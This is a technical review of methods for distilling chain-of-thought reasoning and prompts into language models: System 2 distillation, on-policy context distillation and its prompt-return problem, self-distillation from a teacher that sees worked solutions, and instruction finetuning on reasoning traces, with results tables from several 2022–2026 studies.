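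They ran several System 2 methods on questions without using the correct answers, discarded the intermediate text and finetuned the model on the final responses. To filter out unreliable targets, they usually sampled several responses and kept the majority answer. When the task was judging which of two texts is better, they kept only the cases where swapping the order of the texts did not change the verdict. The table gives accuracy in percent, or agreement with human judges for the fourth task.

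| Task | Method with intermediate text | Direct answer before | With the method | Direct answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase the question first | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking a flipped coin | Rephrase the question first | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion added | Rewrite the question without the opinion | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
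| Judging which response is better | Score on several criteria, then combine | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | Think step by step | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

The methods in the first four rows mainly help the model understand the request, ignore a distraction or apply a consistent standard, after which the answer takes little calculation. On the last-letter task, accuracy reached 98% after only three training steps, so the model must have been close to solving the task already. Part of that accuracy came from the filter, since the student got 87.5% without it. A student trained on the model's own direct answers, filtered by the same vote, got 69.5%. The savings can also be large. The distilled judge wrote four tokens per comparison, while the original method wrote about 2,100.

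On GSM8K, 5,000 training steps brought no gain, even though the baseline model had only eight answer-only examples in its prompt. Only 57% of the targets were correct, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) finetuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on multiplication. Models trained to give the product directly began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit problems and failed completely on larger numbers, while models trained to write out the steps were nearly perfect. Yu and colleagues mention other attempts to remove the steps gradually, which works much better than removing them at once but not as well as writing them out.

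The theory of transformer depth may explain why addition went so much better than multiplication. A circuit of fixed depth can add two numbers of any length, because it can work out all the carries in parallel, but a fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size cannot multiply long numbers. This result concerns long inputs, so it doesn't strictly explain a failure at three digits, but it suggests that distilling the steps away should work when a network can do the calculation in parallel and fail when each step depends on the one before.

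A network may have a shorter route to an answer than step-by-step reasoning, even if it fails to learn to answer directly. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) rotated a model's last internal state once, after it had read a question and before it began to answer. Across 25 tasks, this raised the mean accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%. Step-by-step reasoning reached 69% and used ten times as many tokens. But they built a separate direction for each question, from internal states already sorted by whether they led to the correct answer. The result shows that a shorter route often exists, but this method needs the correct answer to find it. They leave training a model to find the route to future work.

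Some recent methods shorten the steps without removing them entirely. In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student writes a trace and a larger teacher, instructed not to add ideas or change the approach, rewrites it more concisely. The student then trains on the shorter version. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher two contexts, one favouring light thinking and the other heavy thinking, and reinforces the parts of the student's output that are more likely under the light-thinking context. Training on this comparison shortened responses and raised accuracy, but training on the light-thinking context alone did not make responses efficient.

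### Training on the student's own responses

A student trained on the teacher's responses learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead to a point that no training example covered. This problem gets worse as the trace gets longer. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the student on responses that it writes itself, without the prompt.

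Their loss follows from the reverse KL divergence between whole responses, with the student p_θ first and the prompted teacher p_T second:

D(p_θ ‖ p_T) = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) log [ p_θ(y | x) / p_T(y | c, x) ]

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm becomes a sum over positions t:

D(p_θ ‖ p_T) = E_{y ~ p_θ} Σ_t D( p_θ(· | x, y_{<t}) ‖ p_T(· | c, x, y_{<t}) )

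Here y_{<t} is the part of the response before position t. The student comes first in the divergence, so the average is over responses sampled from the student. Putting the teacher first would average over the teacher's responses, which is ordinary prompt distillation. Ye and colleagues also divide the sum by the number of tokens in the response.

The student answers a question without the prompt. The teacher then processes the prompt, the question and the student's response, and computes probabilities for the next token at every position in the response, without generating any text itself. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position, including those the student reached by making a mistake.

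Take the first position of a response to the school problem, and suppose there are only two possible tokens. One begins a worked solution and the other begins a bare answer. The prompted teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, which give the divergence in units called nats, the two directions are

forward: 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368

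reverse: 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511

The student gives the first token a lower probability than the teacher does, which produces the forward divergence. It also assigns half its probability to the second token, which the teacher rarely generates, and this produces the reverse divergence.

Reverse KL penalizes the student less than forward KL does for dropping something the teacher does, such as one of the two methods for the school problem. The student can therefore produce only the teacher's most likely option with little penalty. This is useful when the student is too weak to copy everything the teacher does, but it can also make responses less varied.

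### Results on mathematics and medicine

Ye and colleagues compared the original model without the prompt, the same model with the prompt, a student trained by ordinary distillation, and a student trained on its own responses. In each row, the teacher and student started as the same model, and the teacher stayed fixed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
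|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

The prompt for mathematics was a list of general lessons that Qwen3-8B had drawn from its own attempts at other problems, without seeing the correct answers. One lesson was that remainders often repeat in cycles, which can save a great deal of calculation. The prompt did not tell the model to reason step by step, but the model was in thinking mode and wrote long traces anyway. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn advice about mathematics, not whether distillation can get it to reason. Training lasted 50 steps, the test had 1,000 problems, and the trained and prompted scores are averages over three randomly chosen lists.

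The medical test used 500 multiple-choice questions and a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before every question) that earlier research had optimised for the task. With so few questions, the 1.5-point gap between the two kinds of distillation for Llama-3.1-8B could easily be chance. But on-policy training scored higher for all three models on this test, and for two of the three on a separate test of classifying harmful content.

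Ye and colleagues checked for damage to other abilities with IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its response. The score was 81.3% before the mathematics training, and afterwards it was 81.2% with ordinary distillation and 81.7% with the on-policy version. The difference was clearer for Qwen3-1.7B after it learned a small navigation game called Frozen Lake. Its score fell from 67.3% to 65.1% with ordinary distillation, but only to 67.1% with on-policy training.

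Accuracy on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, was 53.9% when the teacher was kept fixed, but only 18.8% when its weights changed along with the student's. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to instability, because the student's target changed with every update.

### Can a student beat its prompted teacher?

The student did better than its teacher in every row of the table above. This is odd, because a student that minimised the loss perfectly would give the same probabilities as its teacher and so have the same accuracy. Snell and colleagues treat the teacher's performance as a general upper bound on the student's.

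Ye and colleagues suggest that the student gains from training on questions the original model had not seen. In the mathematics experiment, though, these questions came without correct answers, so the student could learn only from the teacher's probabilities. By seeing how the prompt changes responses to thousands of questions, the student may learn a general habit and avoid some of the errors the teacher makes when it applies a long list of lessons to a single problem. Reverse KL may also help, since it penalises the student little for settling on the teacher's most probable option, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary distillation also beat the prompted teacher.

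Part of the gain may come from how they chose the final model. They saved a copy of the student every two steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy. Picking the best of about 25 copies could add a point or two by luck, an advantage the prompted model didn't have.

Later results make this more plausible. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built on the same code but averaged the last three saved versions. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 75.8% without a prompt, 78.9% with general advice on problem-solving, and 77.4% after on-policy distillation, so training recovered about half of the prompt's benefit. Across eight combinations of model and task in medicine and harmful-content classification, the student beat the prompted original only once. These experiments also used different prompts and longer training, so the choice of version may not fully explain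 the difference. Still, developers can probably expect distillation to recover much of a prompt's benefit, but should not count on more.

### When the prompt comes back

A student that has fully absorbed a prompt should respond the same way whether or not the prompt is there. In June 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues reported that students often do not. They trained students by on-policy distillation in 14 configurations, covering medical questions, harmful content, two text games and mathematics. When they then put the original prompt back, accuracy fell in eight of the 14.

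The fall was about two points or less in four of the eight and between 9 and 18 points in the other four. Before training, the medical prompt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 60.0% to 73.2%. After training, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it. With the prompt added back, the model missed 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

This happened much less in mathematics. Qwen3-8B still gained a point from the prompt after training. Qwen3-1.7B had nearly the same accuracy with and without it, although 15.9% of its correct answers became wrong when the prompt was added back. But the mathematics responses were sampled randomly, so some answers would have changed on a second attempt even with the same input.

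Wang, Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which compares the prompted teacher only with the unprompted student. The loss doesn't control how the student responds when the prompt is present, and training without the prompt can change those responses too. Bhargava and Witkowski found that putting a distilled prompt back strengthens its effect. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that already follows an instruction may overdo it when given the instruction again.

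One remedy is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. The student's responses with and without the prompt would be identical if both matches were perfect, but they can still differ if the matches are imperfect. In a test on medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the prompt dropped to about 66% early in training before it slowly recovered.

Wang, Chen and colleagues instead add a term that ties the student's two kinds of response together directly:

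L = D( p_θ(· | x) ‖ p_T(· | c, x) ) + β · D( p̄_θ(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | c, x) )

The first term is the on-policy loss, applied at each position as before. The second compares the student without the prompt to the student with it, and β sets its weight, usually 0.5. The bar means that the student's probabilities without the prompt are held fixed in this term, so only its probabilities with the prompt move towards them. The second term reuses responses the student has already written, so it adds just one pass through the network per training step. When the researchers let both sides move, most of the benefit disappeared.

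The table shows accuracy or games won, in percent, for some of the configurations.

| Student and task | On-policy: no prompt | On-policy: prompt returned | Anchored: no prompt | Anchored: prompt returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | 74.8 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 63.8 | 52.6 | 69.5 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Sokoban | 51.0 | 32.8 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 73.4 | 86.5 | 74.5 | 70.1 |
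| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 77.4 | 78.4 | 78.0 | 77.8 |

In 12 of the 14 configurations, anchoring reduced the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned. The average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. Accuracy without the prompt usually stayed the same or rose slightly. Each configuration had only one training run, so the small differences may not replicate, but the large ones on medicine and Sokoban are unlikely to be due to chance.

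Anchoring can hurt a student that has not absorbed everything in the prompt, as the fourth row shows. Without anchoring, that student's win rate was 13 points higher with the prompt than without it. Tying the two kinds of response together removed that advantage and lowered the student's win rate with the prompt by 16 points. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest adjusting the strength of the anchor to how much of the prompt the student has absorbed, which a developer can estimate by testing the student with and without the prompt during training.

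## Self-distillation from a copy that has seen the solution

The prompts in the previous section gave the teacher the same advice for every question. On-policy self-distillation instead gives the teacher the worked solution to each problem, while the student sees only the problem. Unlike general advice, the solution to one problem is no use for the next. The student therefore benefits only if it learns something general about reasoning from the teacher's scores, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

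### How the copy scores an attempt

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) start with one model and a set of problems with verified solutions. A training step on the school problem would go as follows.

1. The student receives the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the problem, the solution (half of 834 is 417, and 3 × 417 is 1,251) and an instruction to understand the solution and then solve the problem its own way. It writes no solution of its own and only scores the student's attempt token by token, as in on-policy prompt distillation.
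3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the attempt has reached "one third of the school is", and the student gives equal probability to 417 and to 278, which is a third of the wrong number. The teacher has 417 in its prompt and strongly favours it, so the correction comes at the point where the attempt could go wrong. The loss is

L(θ) = E (1/|y|) Σ_t D( p_T(· | x, s, y_{<t}) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y_{<t}) )

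where s is the solution, y the student's attempt and |y| its length. This is close to the on-policy loss for distilling a prompt, with the solution in place of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues use forward KL instead of reverse, though the method also works with other divergences.

### The case for the method

Reinforcement learning usually marks a whole attempt right or wrong and gives every token in it the same credit. If all sampled attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from them. Self-distillation gives a separate target at each token and needs only one attempt per problem and no stronger model. Zhao and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on Qwen3-1.7B. Within 100 steps, more than half of the GRPO batches had no variation in reward. Self-distillation scored higher after the same number of steps, although its attempts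 were limited to 1,024 tokens and GRPO's to about 16,000.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reran the comparison in *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026), using three sets of competition problems: AIME 2024 and 2025, from an American school contest, and HMMT 2025, from a contest run by Harvard and MIT students. Self-distillation raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 36.7% to 41.1%, compared with 37.7% for GRPO and 38.9% for supervised finetuning. The larger models gained less. Qwen3-8B went from 62.3% to 63.6%, and Qwen3-4B did not improve.

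*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, in which the teacher's privileged context is instead feedback, such as an error message, or the student's own successful attempt at the same problem. In one example, the student wrote a function that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities dropped where the code went wrong and barely changed elsewhere. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. Across science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and the improved GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's responses were up to 11 times shorter.

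There is also a theoretical argument, which Shenfeld and colleagues made in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a paper on teaching models new tasks without losing old ones. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, trace it to the assumption that the teacher approximates an ideal one:

p*(y | x) = p_θ(y | x) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here R(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, β sets how strongly the teacher favours correct responses, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If the student is right 30% of the time and β is 1, this teacher is right 54% of the time. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that moving towards such a teacher changes the student's weights in the same direction as maximising expected reward.

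The ideal teacher multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. A long response in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it is scaled up by as much as a short one. A copy of the model with the solution in its prompt may treat the two very differently.

### Why imitating an informed teacher can damage reasoning

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how a solution in the prompt changes what a model writes. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a thinking model, had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They varied the help in the prompt and counted how often the model used ten words that express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

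| Help in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Response written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its trace | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Short, confident responses work when the model can see the solution. To test what happens when a model imitates that style without seeing the solution, Kim and colleagues finetuned one copy of the model on 800 responses written without help and another on 800 written with the full solution. The first copy's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.0% on AIME 2024 and from 92.2% to 90.9% on MATH-500. The second copy's accuracy fell much further, to 20.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.5% on MATH-500. All the training responses were correct, so wrong answers in the data cannot explain the drop.

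SDPO did similar damage when the model trained on its own attempts at about 14,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the trace from the teacher's copy of the solution reduced the drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it. In a further test, GRPO included a penalty for using the ten uncertainty words, even in correct responses. Accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing these words contributes to the damage, but the penalty also shortened the responses, so the test does not separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing less.

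SDPO's results also depended on the number of training problems. With 128 or fewer, it quickly raised Qwen3-8B's training score while making responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On problems outside the training set, the SDPO-trained model scored below the original even with the largest set, and smaller sets lowered its score further. A model trained repeatedly on the same few problems can solve them without checking and searching. That may explain SDPO's success in chemistry, where the 2,400 questions are of only six types.

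This method can lower the scores of thinking models, which already check their own work. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five of them on 15,000 mathematics problems, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt. All five got worse on average across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Qwen3-1.7B fell most, from 37.2% to 30.8%, and Olmo-3-7B-Think least, from 61.2% to 60.4%.

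Training stopped attempts at 4,096 tokens, whereas the tests allowed 38,912, so the models might have learned to stop early. Kaur and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B under the same limit with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher hadn't seen the solutions but fell to 35.0% when it had, so the short limit can't fully explain the drop.

When the tests allowed only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models did about as well as the originals or better. The losses appeared at 32,000 tokens and above, where the original models gained most from continuing to search. A developer who has to keep traces short might accept these losses.

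The teacher's scores suggest how the search disappears. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student wrote "but" before correcting itself. The teacher with the solution gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. Across sampled attempts, including a solution in the prompt also reduced the median share of positions where no single next token clearly dominated from about 8% to 3.5%. Kaur and colleagues consider this a plausible mechanism but not proof of the cause.

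Self-distillation did not cause this harm when the student practised with thinking mode off. When tested with thinking on, Qwen3-4B scored 59.1% before training, 59.0% after practising with thinking off, and 53.2% after practising with thinking on. This difference probably explains much of the conflict with the gains Zhao and colleagues reported, because their students also practised with thinking off.

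### Training away from the teacher

He, Li and colleagues (November 2026) argued in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that the successful version of the method does not imitate the teacher at all. They trained three Qwen3 models and kept thinking mode off for the teacher, the student and the tests.

With the plain forward KL loss, the students moved closer to the teacher but performed worse. Qwen3-1.7B's responses shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 43.3% to 30.0%.

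Zhao and colleagues recommend capping each token's contribution to the divergence, because they found that a few stylistic tokens outweighed the mathematical ones. With a cap of 0.0000001, Qwen3-8B improved from 26.3% to 49.6%, and its responses grew from 5,800 tokens to about 13,200. Yet its divergence from the teacher increased throughout training. He and colleagues explain this through the gradient, the direction in which the loss pushes the student's probabilities. An invented example with two possible tokens illustrates their explanation.

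1. The student gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" 0.4. The teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives them 0.9 and 0.1.
2. Each token contributes q log(q/p) to the divergence, where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. "So" contributes 0.365 and "wait" contributes −0.139.
3. The cap replaces 0.365 with 0.0000001. This is a constant, so raising the probability of "so" no longer reduces the loss.
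4. The negative term is below the cap and still counts. It becomes more negative as the student's probability of "wait" rises, so training raises that probability, although the teacher's is lower.
5. The two probabilities must sum to one, so "so" becomes less likely.

In general, the capped loss has the same gradient as plain forward KL towards a new target,

r(v) = q(v) · 1[v is uncapped] + Q · p(v)

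where Q is the teacher's total probability on the capped tokens. In the example, Q is 0.9 and the target for "wait" is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The student began at 0.40 and the teacher at 0.10, so the student moves away from the teacher. With a larger cap, small disagreements would still pull the student towards the teacher, so this account fits very small caps best.

He and colleagues then deliberately reversed the teacher's effect. Their target is proportional to p(v) · [p(v)/q(v)]ⁿ, which favours tokens to which the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does. With n = 1, the target for "wait" in the example is 0.80. At that strength the models improved quickly, but then generated text until they hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens, and accuracy fell to zero by step 60. With n = 0.1, the three models peaked at 39.6%, 65.8% and 73.3% on AIME 2024, up from about 14%, 23% and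 27%.

Reversal also worked when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem. With n = 1, the models in this setup reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% after 30 steps. The student can't have learned the mathematics of the relevant solution here, because its teacher never saw it. Relevant and irrelevant solutions pushed more than 91% of the strongly affected tokens in the same direction, and in both cases the teacher mostly suppressed words such as "maybe", "however" and "wait".

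This is strong evidence for elicitation. Qwen3-8B already scores about 76% on AIME 2024 when a user switches thinking mode on, so reversal mostly recovers an ability the model already had and makes it available with thinking off. He and colleagues used one random seed and picked the best scores on a test of 30 problems, but gains of 25 to 46 points are far too large to be due to luck. Longer responses alone did not produce these gains. When the teacher saw only a final answer that matched the student's, reversal extended Qwen3-1.7B's responses to the limit but raised accuracy only from 14.8% to 16.3%.

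In August, Shrestha and Tessier had found a similar result without reversing anything (*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, 2026). Using the same tiny cap and a teacher with thinking off, they raised Qwen3-8B's average on four mathematics tests from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher was given correct solutions, and to 67.6% when it was given solutions to other problems.

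### The October 2026 audit

Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested SDPO on the same 131 programming problems, withholding only some of the test cases that check each program. To test whether the gains carry over to new problems, Adhinarta and colleagues trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The table shows the change in accuracy on the unseen problems after 200 steps, in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

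| Model | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO's gains on its training problems were large and mostly carried over to new test cases for those problems. Qwen3-8B gained 23.1 points on the old test cases and 18.4 on the new ones. The models had therefore learned to solve these particular problems, and they also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each. After 80 steps, SDPO led GRPO on the training problems, as Hübotter and colleagues had reported, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen3 models after about 160 steps.

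The next experiment trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects and tested it on all five. The table gives accuracy on the training subject (in percent), then the average change in accuracy on the other four (in percentage points).

| Trained on | Before | SDPO | GRPO | Other subjects, SDPO | Other subjects, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
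| Materials science | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Training with SDPO on physics lowered accuracy on tool use from 57.9% to 12.5%, though the result varied greatly between runs. SDPO kept its lead in chemistry after the longer training, so it can still be a good choice for a model with one narrow job. The audit also doesn't undermine Hübotter and colleagues' use of SDPO on individual programming questions so hard that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving them in 64 attempts. SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Generalisation doesn't matter when the goal is to solve one question, and the error messages give the model information it did not have before.

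In the mathematics experiments, Zhao and colleagues had turned thinking on for the teacher and off for the student, so the teacher had two advantages, the solution and thinking mode. Adhinarta and colleagues varied these separately in their audit. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B averaged 19.3% on the three sets of contest problems before training, and the table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher thinking on (%) | Teacher thinking off (%) |
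|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| Solution to another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

The gain depended on the teacher's mode, and the correct solution added nothing. Qwen3-4B did benefit from having a solution in the prompt, but it scored about the same with a wrong solution (46.1%) as with the correct one (45.8%), compared with 34.4% with none. The students' responses also came to resemble thinking mode. They were about three to six times longer, and in some settings up to 70% contained the marker that closes a block of thinking, although the prompt had already closed it. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B could already reason at length, and it gained only about two points from any version of the training.

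The right-hand column is hard to reconcile with the large gains that He and colleagues, and Shrestha and Tessier, obtained from teachers with thinking off. Their settings differ in several ways, and a smaller cap could explain the discrepancy, but the audit does not test this.

Finally, the audit measured the cosine between each method's first update and the direction that would raise reward on unseen problems, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the cosine was +0.12 for GRPO and about −0.16 for the versions of self-distillation. The informed teacher is therefore a poor approximation of the ideal one. But the cosine is a weak predictor of final accuracy, because the versions with a thinking teacher also scored about −0.16 and still greatly improved the student's accuracy with thinking off.

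### What the teacher should see

A teacher that has seen the solution can use it to reach the right answer, but often misses the student's mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, collected 35 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 12 times out of 12. On new attempts, the model succeeded 0% of the time without the solution and 58.6% of the time with it. But across three sizes of Qwen3, teachers with the solution flagged only 13% to 26% of partial attempts that contained an error. The original case for the method relied on the teacher both solving the problem and recognising where the student went wrong.

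One fix is to show the teacher less of the solution. When Kaur and colleagues gave it only the final answer, thinking models kept more of their accuracy on long attempts but gained less on short ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues keep the structure of the solution and remove its wording. A larger model rewrites each solution as a starting point, a goal, constraints and a sequence of steps, leaving out the final answer. For the school problem, the starting point could be that 834 students make up two-thirds of the school, the goal to find the total, the constraint that it must be a whole number above 834, and the steps to halve and then triple. This raised the averages for the three Qwen3 models to 43.1%, 64.3% and 65.4%, about two to three points above ordinary self-distillation. They picked the best saved version separately for each test, which inflates the scores of all the trained models,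 but the new method had the highest average at every model size.

The solution shown to the teacher need not be correct. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher traces from a stronger model, some of which ended in wrong answers. Qwen3-4B gained 1.95 points on mathematics with either correct or incorrect traces. On problems with images, a related model gained 3.7 points with correct traces and 3.0 with incorrect ones. A trace with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps, and most of the student's attempts hit the length limit before giving an answer.

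Relevance mattered more for image problems than for text. On image problems, a trace from another problem changed the teacher's predictions only about a quarter as much as a relevant one, and in a rather different direction. Radevski and colleagues measured these changes before training, so they don't show how much an unrelated trace would have lowered accuracy. Still, the results suggest that some privileged teachers do more than trigger longer thinking.

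The best evidence that showing the teacher a solution can help the student comes from Purified OPSD, which reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the model's predictions without the solution. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with thinking on for both teacher and student. Without the solution, the teacher would be identical to the student at the start and teach it nothing, so any gain can't come from a difference in mode. After 100 steps, ordinary self-distillation had lowered the Qwen3 models' average accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while the purified version had raised it by 0.7 to 1.9. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 55.8% before training, 52.4% after ordinary self-distillation and 58.5% after the purified version.

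## Instruction finetuning on worked solutions

Instruction finetuning trains the model to write the worked solution, whereas self-distillation shows it only to the teacher. Training uses the ordinary supervised loss, so the result depends heavily on the solutions. These can come from people, a larger model, or the model's own attempts that reach the right answer.

### What goes into the training set

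Each record pairs a request with a target response. For the school problem, a record with written reasoning could look like this.

| Part | Text | Carries loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | At one school, 834 students study music, which is two-thirds of all its students. How many students does it have? Let's think step by step. | No |
| Working | Two-thirds of the school is 834 students, so one third is 834 ÷ 2 = 417. The whole school is 3 × 417 = 1,251. | Yes |
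| Answer | The answer is 1,251. | Yes |
| End | A marker that ends the response | Yes |

The model reads the request but usually isn't trained to predict its tokens. Every token it is trained to predict has the same weight in the loss, whether it belongs to a correct step or an incorrect one. If the working takes 45 tokens and the answer 5, the working accounts for nine-tenths of the terms in the loss.

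Most training sets also contain direct records, which pair a request for only the number with the target "1,251". The model can then learn from the wording of the request whether to write steps. Developers use the same principle to give one model both a thinking mode and a direct mode.

Some finetuning records include solved examples in the request, as in few-shot prompting. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *The Flan Collection* that making 5% of the records few-shot improved accuracy even on prompts without examples. Fu (2025) reports in *Improving Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* that small models trained with examples in the request kept the ability to answer both with and without them, while those trained without examples became worse at using them.

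Fu also shows why the other data in the training mix matters. Small Flan-T5 models trained only on mathematics, using reasoning traces from a larger model, gained about 10 points on average across four mathematics datasets. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, they immediately stopped benefiting from step-by-step prompts and later lost much of their ability to answer directly.

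### Nine reasoning datasets among 1,836 tasks

In October 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google finetuned PaLM on 1,836 language tasks and called the result Flan-PaLM. Only nine of the tasks included written reasoning. The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*, a news report, says that these nine considerably improved step-by-step reasoning compared with earlier Flan models. Users could now simply ask for steps, without putting worked examples in the prompt.

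PaLM already responded strongly to "Let's think step by step" before this training, so finetuning probably strengthened an existing response. This likely happened because the training set contained requests for step-by-step reasoning, followed by that reasoning.

Longpre, Chung and colleagues measured what the written reasoning contributed to a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model by leaving out one ingredient at a time. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent when it was asked for steps, first without and then with examples in the prompt.

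| Training mixture | Five reasoning datasets | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 35.8 / 34.1 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
| No written reasoning | 28.8 / 24.6 | 18.2 / 12.0 |
| No inverted tasks (given the answer, write the question) | 32.2 / 23.5 | 15.7 / 13.0 |
| No balancing of data sources | 32.3 / 30.5 | 13.8 / 15.4 |

Removing written reasoning sharply lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard, but removing unrelated components lowered it about as much. A second experiment, in which Longpre and colleagues weighted all the data sources equally and again removed one at a time, gives clearer evidence. Without written reasoning, the score on the five reasoning datasets fell from 41.4% to 29.1%, while no other removal lowered it by more than three points. Part of that drop may come from lost practice on the same tasks, since GSM8K and StrategyQA are among both the nine training datasets and the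 five test datasets.

Training on written reasoning did not make the model worse at answering directly. On the MMLU exam, the model scored 50.3% without examples in the prompt when trained on the full mixture, compared with 47.5% when trained without the reasoning data.

### More traces for smaller models

Smaller Flan models responded less well when simply told to reason step by step. Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *The CoT Collection*, found that Flan-T5 often wrote no steps even when the prompt asked for them, so they had to force it to write at least eight tokens of reasoning. They attributed this to an imbalance in the training tasks, of which nine included reasoning and 1,827 did not.

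The CoT Collection adds 1.84 million reasoning traces to 1,060 of the Flan tasks, counting each prompt template applied to a dataset as a separate task. OpenAI's Codex wrote the traces after seeing both the question and the correct answer, so it only had to explain the answer. The collection excludes traces that failed quality filters, as well as tasks such as sentiment analysis, for which the explanations were short and uninformative.

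| Model | BIG-Bench Hard with steps (%) | Direct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| The same, then trained on the traces | 38.4 | 36.2 |
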